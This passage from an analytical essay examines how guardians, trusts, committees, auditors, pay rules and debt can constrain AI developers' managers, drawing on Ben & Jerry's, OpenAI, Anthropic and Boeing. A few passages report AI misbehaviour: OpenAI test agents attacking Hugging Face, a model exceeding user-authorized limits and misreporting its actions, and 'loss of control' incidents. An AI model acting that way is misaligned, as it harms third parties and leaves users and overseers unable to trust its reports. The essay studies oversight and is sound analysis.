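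For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 because the closure would have devastated the local economy. If so, the board did what the founders had wanted it to do.

The open conflict concerned Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. The board, chaired since 2018 by Anuradha Mittal, decided that these sales conflicted with the company's values. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the territories would probably have meant leaving Israel. The chief executive Unilever had appointed added a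 promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned that promise.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and New York's fund sold shares worth $111 million. Zinger, whose licence the guardians had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring to him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

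They then sued Unilever. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. A 2023 amendment also required it to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them. The two sides soon fought over which groups should get the money, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's choices.

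Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Magnum changed the subsidiary's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Unilever had been unable to dismiss this self-appointing board for 25 years, but under Magnum the board lost its seats within weeks through a change in the bylaws. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes, which will stand unless they win.

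### Can guardians do too much?

Critics usually say that mission guardians do too little because founders, investors and staff wear them down. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no agreed measure of benefit to humanity by which to reward guardians. Nobody can dismiss guardians for poor judgment either. They may therefore pursue a cause of their own, or misjudge how much power they have, and harm both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

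Fried and Reiter find the same pattern at OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back. The dismissal endangered the investors' money. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to start rival companies.

Three companies are a very small sample for a general rule. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for about 25 years, OpenAI has had investors under a nonprofit board for about seven, and Anthropic has had its trust for about three. That is two crises in roughly 35 combined years, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for 21 years before it failed. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, but they do not claim that guardians will always fail.

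Their account of OpenAI is also open to dispute. They write that the directors acted "at least in part" out of concern about safety, but the law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Murati wanted Altman to stay, which casts doubt on the idea that his return drove her out. Investors lost nothing in the end, since the delayed share sale went ahead and the company's value later rose about tenfold. No one knows how many safety researchers would have left if the directors had never acted. The OpenAI case therefore illustrates how guardians can put investors' money at risk, but it is a doubtful example of guardians defeating their own mission.

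Unilever's losses are hard to measure too. Fried and Reiter report that it lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same days, and the headline of the article they cite blames rising commodity prices. The headline they cite for the later departure of Unilever's chief executive mentions the arrival of an activist investor and a "GSK debacle", meaning his failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

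Fried, one of the paper's authors, has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes it discusses, according to a note on its title page. The note does not identify the dispute or the side that hired him. Much of the paper's account of Ben & Jerry's comes from Unilever's court filings. The main events are on the public record, so his role gives more reason to doubt the paper's judgments than its facts. The connection matters most for the claim that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which the directors denied.

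Both crises can also be read as cases of guardians having too little power. The guardians had a legal right to make certain decisions but did not control what the company needed to carry them out. Unilever could sell the Israeli business over the board's objections, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. More powerful guardians would have got the boycott or the new chief executive they wanted. Investors would have suffered more, but the mission as the guardians understood it would not have suffered in the same way. So the evidence that guardians hurt investors is stronger than the evidence that they defeat their mission by having too much power. The crises also support the older worry that guardians lose when they confront people the company cannot do without.

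Neither crisis involved misconduct by guardians, because a board that loses its investors money for a cause it believes in is making a legitimate, though perhaps foolish, choice. The paper is relevant to misconduct because investors who fear such choices will ask for weaker guardians, who are less likely to stop managers from deceiving the public. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

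### Foundations that need the profit

Outside AI, foundations and trusts have controlled large companies for generations. The Milton Hershey School Trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and pays for medical research. A foundation also controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg.

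These companies are successful, but their missions depend on profit. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, so they would breach it by choosing directors who gave up profit for some other good. Fried and Reiter quote research by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who find that Novo Nordisk maximizes its cash flows much as its ordinary competitors do. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls to pursue a social aim. Most well-known examples are of the first kind, while OpenAI is of the second.

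Outside investors can lose out even when mission and profit agree. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, also cited in the paper, found that the trust's control of Hershey imposed costs on the company's other shareholders.

Suppose a foundation like Hershey's controlled an AI company considering the two-week delay. Releasing the model early would bring in more money for the school, and the trustees would have no duty to count the $90 million of expected harm to other people. The record of foundation-owned companies shows that an owner without shareholders of its own can run a business well for a long time, but it is little evidence of whether such an owner will give up profit to protect strangers.

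Some companies, such as the clothing maker Patagonia and the German engineering group Bosch, have owners with a social purpose and no outside investors, so they can spend money on that purpose without anyone else's approval. An AI developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars cannot easily copy them. OpenAI falls in between, because its Foundation also owns 26% of the commercial company. Fried and Reiter note that this gives the Foundation's directors some reason to want profits, since they decide which causes the money supports.

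### What the trust has visibly done

The trust's clearest use of its power has been to elect directors. Under Anthropic's charter, the trust would gain the right to choose a majority of the board in May 2027 or when the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic quickly raised that much, according to Fried and Reiter. But it did not announce that trust-appointed directors formed a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

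Fried and Reiter list the trust's four directors at that point as Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei, who is a founder of Anthropic and its president. Excluding her, the trust had chosen three of seven directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the trust's influence as the listing approached and answered "Kinda" when considering whether it really elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised.

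There is no public case of the trust opposing Anthropic's managers. The trustees may have agreed with the decision to drop the promise to pause unilaterally, objected and failed, or won concessions in private. Ben & Jerry's also looked calm from outside for 20 years, though its directors at times considered suing Unilever, so the lack of public conflict is weak evidence either way.

The trustees' experience may partly explain this quiet. In thezvi's view, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the three trustees in January 2026 was an AI researcher, though the trust's design calls for expertise in AI safety. Trustees who cannot judge technical claims themselves depend on what managers tell them, and they cannot object to a skipped test if they never hear about it.

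Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do the public much good if their rivals have none, because those rivals will take up whatever profitable work the guarded companies refuse. This limits what the trust can do about the race between developers. The objection matters less for deception or a secretly broken promise, which the trust could help prevent at Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

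### A share price, rich employees and $895 billion of commitments

Directors can now see every day, in the share price, what investors think of their decisions. Outside shareholders cannot vote out a majority of directors, so a falling price will not remove them from the board. It will still reduce the value of everyone's shares and make it more expensive to raise money or hire staff with equity. Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. The warning should protect the company from accusations that it hid this possibility, and a board that later orders a delay can cite it.

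The listing has also let employees turn shares into cash. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to $2 million of shares from each long-serving employee, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. At the listing, the company was worth about 18 times as much. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and most must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

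Staff may resist costly safety measures most in the months before they can sell their shares. Their resistance could then fall, because an employee who has sold half her shares loses half as much from such a measure. She can also afford to resign in protest. The founders must hold their shares for up to a year. Each has about $20 billion in shares at the offering price and would still have about $4 billion after giving 80% to charity, as they have pledged.

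A safety-minded trustee would worry more about the suppliers. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Google and Amazon, two of its main cloud providers, each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent, were among the companies that bought another $26 billion of shares privately alongside the offering. Google's and Amazon's Class N shares carry almost no votes, but the two companies are superstakeholders, and their influence never depended on votes.

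Anthropic could afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private sale brought in another $107.3 billion. The total is more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. But that $69.8 billion slightly exceeds a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic's total commitments of $895.4 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic has to grow very quickly to pay them, and it cannot cancel most of its cloud agreements.

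A trust-appointed majority that wanted a long pause would therefore have to pay for computing power the company was not using, regardless of who could vote on the pause. The trust had no veto over major transactions before the listing, and nothing public suggests that the trustees had to approve these contracts. To keep a pause possible, trustees would need a say in how much computing power Anthropic commits to buy, years before any dangerous model exists.

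## Can committees, auditors and pay rules change what managers do?

Trustees and directors meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know about a model from the company's managers, who decide which tests to run and what to report. Much therefore depends on who can refuse managers, who checks their work and what they earn from a release.

### One release at OpenAI

Suppose the company in the testing example were OpenAI. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first test whether the model has reached a danger level in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in its ability to speed up AI research. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests. If the model has reached a danger level, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

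The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The group cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice, because he may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse his decision.

The two weeks of tests might never become an issue for any of them. OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The accident in the example would do $10 billion of harm, which is ten times the threshold for a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 but far below OpenAI's. The advisory group could therefore know of the 1% chance and still properly recommend release. OpenAI has other safety rules for lesser harms, but they do not go through this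 chain.

The order of the steps matters too. In an invented example, the advisory group notices a serious flaw 80% of the time, the chief executive delays the release in 70% of those cases, and the committee overrules him in 30% of the rest. The chance of a delay is 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 63%. The committee adds only seven percentage points because it can act only on flaws that someone has found. Raising the advisory group's detection rate from 80% to 90% would add eight points, slightly more than the committee contributes.

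*OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided its work among other teams. The team had assessed the most serious risks. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness framework, and the new arrangement may work well, but no single team is now responsible for assessing those risks. Seven months earlier, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company was advertising for someone to lead that work, at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. Because of the equity, that person would have gained from a successful launch, like everyone else involved in the decision except perhaps the chief executive, Sam Altman. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he has large stakes in companies that do business with it.

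### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had trouble staying within the limits of what users had authorized and telling them accurately what it had done (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*).

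This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a product at an awkward moment. It is weaker evidence about the committee, because neither account identifies who made the decision. Managers may have made it themselves without being overruled. They also had unusual reasons for caution, because their agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and regulators were asking questions.

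That attack came from models still in testing. OpenAI changed its rules for testing in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It also adopted a rule that staff must halt a flagged process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A rule like this may restrain managers more than a committee can, because it takes effect without anyone having to persuade a chief executive.

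OpenAI rewrote the framework late. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest danger level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The post refers to the existing framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by then. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and the post does describe stronger safeguards for the model. But OpenAI was still writing its rules for the most dangerous models when it already had one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

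OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European laws, does not change who decides on releases. OpenAI must show the safety committee important changes to the framework, but "for oversight", not for approval.

### Who can say no elsewhere?

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts write a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide together whether the analysis is adequate and whether to go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rivals already impose.

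In other cases the board could presumably order the managers to stop, but the policy does not require anyone to consult the board first. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releases. To intervene, the trust would have to replace directors, which is slow and drastic.

Anthropic does better at letting other people see the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board hears about these complaints every quarter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. If a published report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, Anthropic must have an outsider review the fuller version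 and publish comments.

Google DeepMind's approval chain is the hardest to see from outside. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, required a written safety case for any model that reached a danger level, and a governance body inside Google had to find the case adequate before release. Councils of senior staff reviewed the safety cases. The framework gave no veto to anyone independent of management. A 2026 shareholder proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI failed.

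| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the chief executive | Internal experts | Safety staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils of Google staff |
| Who can overrule them | The Foundation's safety committee | The board; the trust by replacing directors | Alphabet's managers and board |
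| Who gains from the share price | Staff; the Foundation, which owns 26% | Staff; the chief executive, who owns about 2%. Trustees have no stake | Staff, through Alphabet shares |

In all three companies, most of the people who make the first judgment of risk are paid partly in shares. Only OpenAI has a body outside the commercial company with explicit power to stop a release, and only Anthropic requires its overseers to have no financial stake.

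Anthropic's managers recently showed restraint without any visible push from those overseers. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next generation of models, the first stage of building them, by at least six weeks, until January. He called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8% that day, at $99. Share prices move for many reasons, and starting training late costs less than releasing a model late because existing models keep earning money. Still, a listed company announced a delay three times as long as the one in the testing example, and its new shareholders did not punish it.

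### An auditor who reports to the board

Directors could learn more if someone inside the company worked for them rather than for the chief executive. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes internal audit teams, which banks and most listed companies already have. These teams check whether a company's risk management works and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

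Schuett explains the team's place with a model of three "lines". The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk, law or security, who support and challenge the builders. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in the work it checks. In the testing example, the auditor would check whether staff had run all the tests the company promised, whether the results had reached the advisory group unaltered, and whether anyone had followed up the failures. She would not rerun the safety tests herself.

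This addresses the weakness in the earlier calculation, that a committee can act only on what it hears. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could go to internal audit, which would help engineers whom SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be partly because well-run companies tend to have both good audit teams and little fraud.

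He also warns that audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on whether the individuals involved can recognize bad practice. Capture seems the most serious problem. Auditors whose next job or bonus depends on the chief executive have little real independence, even if they are formally independent. Auditors who own shares in the company have the same reason to keep quiet as other employees with equity. Finding skilled auditors is also a problem, because anyone who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities could probably earn more by building models.

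### Boeing and the duty to monitor

Directors who never ask for safety reports can be personally liable. The rule is named after a 1996 Delaware ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. As Delaware's courts now apply it, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on whether the company obeys the law, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. A company's charter cannot excuse directors from damages for this, because the courts treat it as bad faith rather than carelessness.

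Shareholders rarely win these cases, but Boeing's shareholders came closer than most. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the main claims. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, she found that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and gave staff no way to report safety concerns to it. She also found that the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

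Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company rather than to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aviation safety and an ombudsman for its staff. These changes did not fix the problems in Boeing's factory, and in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

The Boeing ruling gives AI developers more reason to have a safety committee than to make it a good one. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's quarterly reports would almost certainly satisfy the first part of the test. The second part could matter more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim. If it is right and the directors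 knew of many such incidents, shareholders could argue that the directors ignored the warnings.

Shareholders suing over this duty face two obstacles. The first is that courts apply it mainly to breaches of law and are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a lawful business risk. Skipping a test that no law requires would probably not be enough for a claim, but skipping one promised in a company's framework might be, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The second is that any money recovered would go to the company. The 2% or $2 million minimum shareholding for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty should not apply, since this is a different duty, so a much smaller shareholder of Anthropic could probably bring the case.

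### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. Microsoft did not sign. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it too, and have a board committee oversee both sets of reports.

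The second layer resembles Schuett's internal audit, and the fourth gives it someone to report to. But in the later commitments the team's task became to "monitor model safety", which is closer to second-line work. If the team also audited that monitoring, it would be checking its own work.

On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December requirement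 on auditors by signing a contract.

The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no standard for audits. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules, so readers know what a clean report means. Without equivalent rules for AI, two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. His criticism goes too far, since outside testers have found real faults, but the lack of a standard partly justifies it. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its recommendations into law later.

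### Who pays the auditor?

The companies will choose and hire their own auditors. Most of the likely candidates are small nonprofits, and long-term funding for the work is unsettled, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The researchers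 changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole effect. Emissions are also much easier to measure than the safety of a model. But the six companies could easily copy the central fund. If each paid $10 million a year into it, an auditor could write a harsh report about one company without losing the work.

OpenAI's arrangements show that access can matter as much as money. In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and said the programme supported its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will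 look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like consulting than auditing.

Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes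 the choice of organizations but thinks OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. This is not misconduct, because OpenAI is doing it openly.

Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe it fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. In the testing example, the auditor would most need to hear from the tester who knows that managers skipped two weeks of work, but that tester also has the most to fear from talking.

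### Bonuses for social goals

A company could also change what managers want by paying them for safety. Many large companies already tie part of their executives' pay to environmental or social goals, and the results are discouraging.

In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita found that slightly more than half of the large American companies in the S&P 100 index used environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in setting the chief executive's pay. The goals usually covered a narrow part of what the company did to workers, customers or the environment, and in most cases outsiders could not tell whether the executive had earned the bonus. Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that such bonuses may mainly raise pay, and that rewarding the few things a company can measure draws effort away from the rest.

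*ESG Overperformance?*, by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, examines whether executives at S&P 500 companies hit the targets. Only 2% of the companies that disclosed results had missed all their ESG targets, while 22% had missed all their financial ones. Easy targets are a more likely explanation than hard work, because executives influence the boards that set the targets. A safety bonus that almost every executive receives would work like salary and give them little reason to improve safety.

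### Cutting an award after a safety failure

A penalty may work better than a bonus, but it can still be too small. Suppose the chief executive in the testing example owns 2% of the company and has been promised a further $20 million of shares, which the board will cancel if a model causes a serious accident. Skipping the tests saves the company $40 million, so his own stake gains $800,000. He skips them, because the added risk of losing the award is only 1%, an expected loss of $200,000.

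Taking away a manager's pay award if the company is penalised restrains hired managers much better than founders. The threat works when the award, multiplied by the added chance of a penalty, is greater than the manager's share of the company's gain. Suppose skipping tests gains the company $40 million and raises the chance of a penalty by one percentage point. A manager with a $20 million award then has an expected loss of $200,000. A hired manager who owns 0.1% of the company gains only $40,000 by skipping the tests, so the threat is enough to make her wait. A founder who owns 2% gains $800,000, so his award would have to exceed $80 million. An exception might be a founder who has pledged 80% of his shares to charity, as Anthropic's have. He would keep only $160,000 of the gain, so the $20 million award would be enough to deter him unless he cares about the charity's money as much as his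 own.

The penalty deters far more if the board imposes it for skipping a test rather than for an accident. If an auditor has a 50% chance of discovering that managers skipped promised tests, the expected loss is $10 million, more than twelve times the founder's gain. This also fits the definition of misconduct better, since managers can control whether they keep a promise but not whether breaking it leads to an accident.

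One weakness of pay penalties is that managers can influence the measures behind them. If the board cancels awards after more than ten serious incidents in a year, a manager who expects twelve can prevent two or reclassify two as minor, and reclassifying is easier. If the board penalizes skipped tests, managers can promise fewer tests. These penalties need an auditor and a list of tests that managers do not control.

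Timing also weakens the threat of cancelled pay. Suppose the $20 million vests, or becomes the manager's own, in three equal parts at the end of each of three years, and an accident is equally likely to come to light in any of the five years after release. The board could cancel $20 million in the first year, $13.3 million in the second, $6.7 million in the third and nothing after that, an average of $8 million. The manager's expected loss from a 1% risk of an accident falls from $200,000 to $80,000. Even the worst AI accidents might take longer than five years to appear.

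Boards can try to take back pay that has already vested, but American stock exchanges require this only when a company has to correct its accounts. The rule protects investors from false figures and doesn't cover harm to the public from dangerous products. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of both 737 MAX crashes, lost his job in December 2019 and got no severance pay, but left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Britain went further with its banks after the 2008 financial crisis, requiring them to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years.

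### Does any AI developer tie pay to safety?

Among the main developers, Microsoft comes closest to tying executives' pay to the behaviour of AI models. In 2024, after Chinese and Russian hackers broke into its systems, it tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. The cut was a gesture of responsibility, but it was too small a part of his income to change his incentives much. It also concerned the security of Microsoft's systems, not the behaviour of AI models.

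After a panel blew off one of its aircraft in 2024, Boeing based 60% of the annual bonus for employees in its commercial aircraft business on safety and quality. No major AI developer appears to have announced a similar bonus plan, or a rule that cancels executives' shares if they skip a promised safety test. At Meta, most outside investors who voted opposed even a study of linking executives' pay to child safety.

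### Debt that punishes a company for dropping its mission

Pay rules affect only the managers in office at the time. Some scholars have proposed using debt to bind the company itself, whoever runs it. A company could sell social-responsibility bonds, on which it would owe more if it abandoned a stated aim.

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for ten years by issuing a bond at 4%, when ordinary lenders would charge 5%, and so saves $100 million a year. In return, it agrees to pay the lenders an extra $2 billion if it breaks a promise to run certain tests. Skipping the tests to save $40 million would lose the company money on average even if the chance of discovery were only one in twenty, because the expected penalty would be $100 million. The penalty would not deter the company from breaking a promise that cost more than $2 billion to keep, such as a long pause.

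Few people would buy these bonds. The lenders give up $1 billion over the ten years and receive $2 billion only if the company breaks its word. Leaving aside the timing of the payments, they break even if the chance of that is 50%. An investor who trusts the company would therefore expect to lose money, while one who expects to profit must think the company will probably cheat, and would want it to. People who want the tests run benefit just as much if someone else buys the bonds, so each has a reason to leave it to others. The same problem stopped anyone from buying out the polluter in Hart and Zingales's model.

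Investors buy sustainability-linked bonds, which raise the interest rate if a company misses an environmental target. The increase is often only a quarter of a percentage point. The Italian energy company Enel had to pay that much more after missing its 2023 emissions target. In *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found that companies issuing early bonds of this kind typically saved more in interest than the largest penalty they risked, so they could miss their targets and still save money.

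Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean designed a stronger version for businesses with a social purpose in *Hunting Stag with FLY Paper* (2013). Their "flexible low-yield" (FLY) debt pays lenders low interest but turns into shares if the founders sell the company. Suppose a company worth $1 billion owes such lenders $100 million and the founders own all the shares, which are therefore worth $900 million. A buyer who will drop the mission offers $1.5 billion. If the debt then turns into 40% of the shares, the lenders receive $600 million and the founders receive $900 million, so the founders gain nothing by selling.

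This could suit a small company whose lenders share its aims. An AI developer that raised $50 billion this way, at three percentage points below the market rate, would need lenders willing to give up $1.5 billion in interest every year. The contract would also have to define when a company has dropped its mission, a question courts have barely begun to answer for public benefit corporations.

In late 2024, OpenAI's investors obtained terms that would have penalized the company if it did not loosen the limits that protected its mission.
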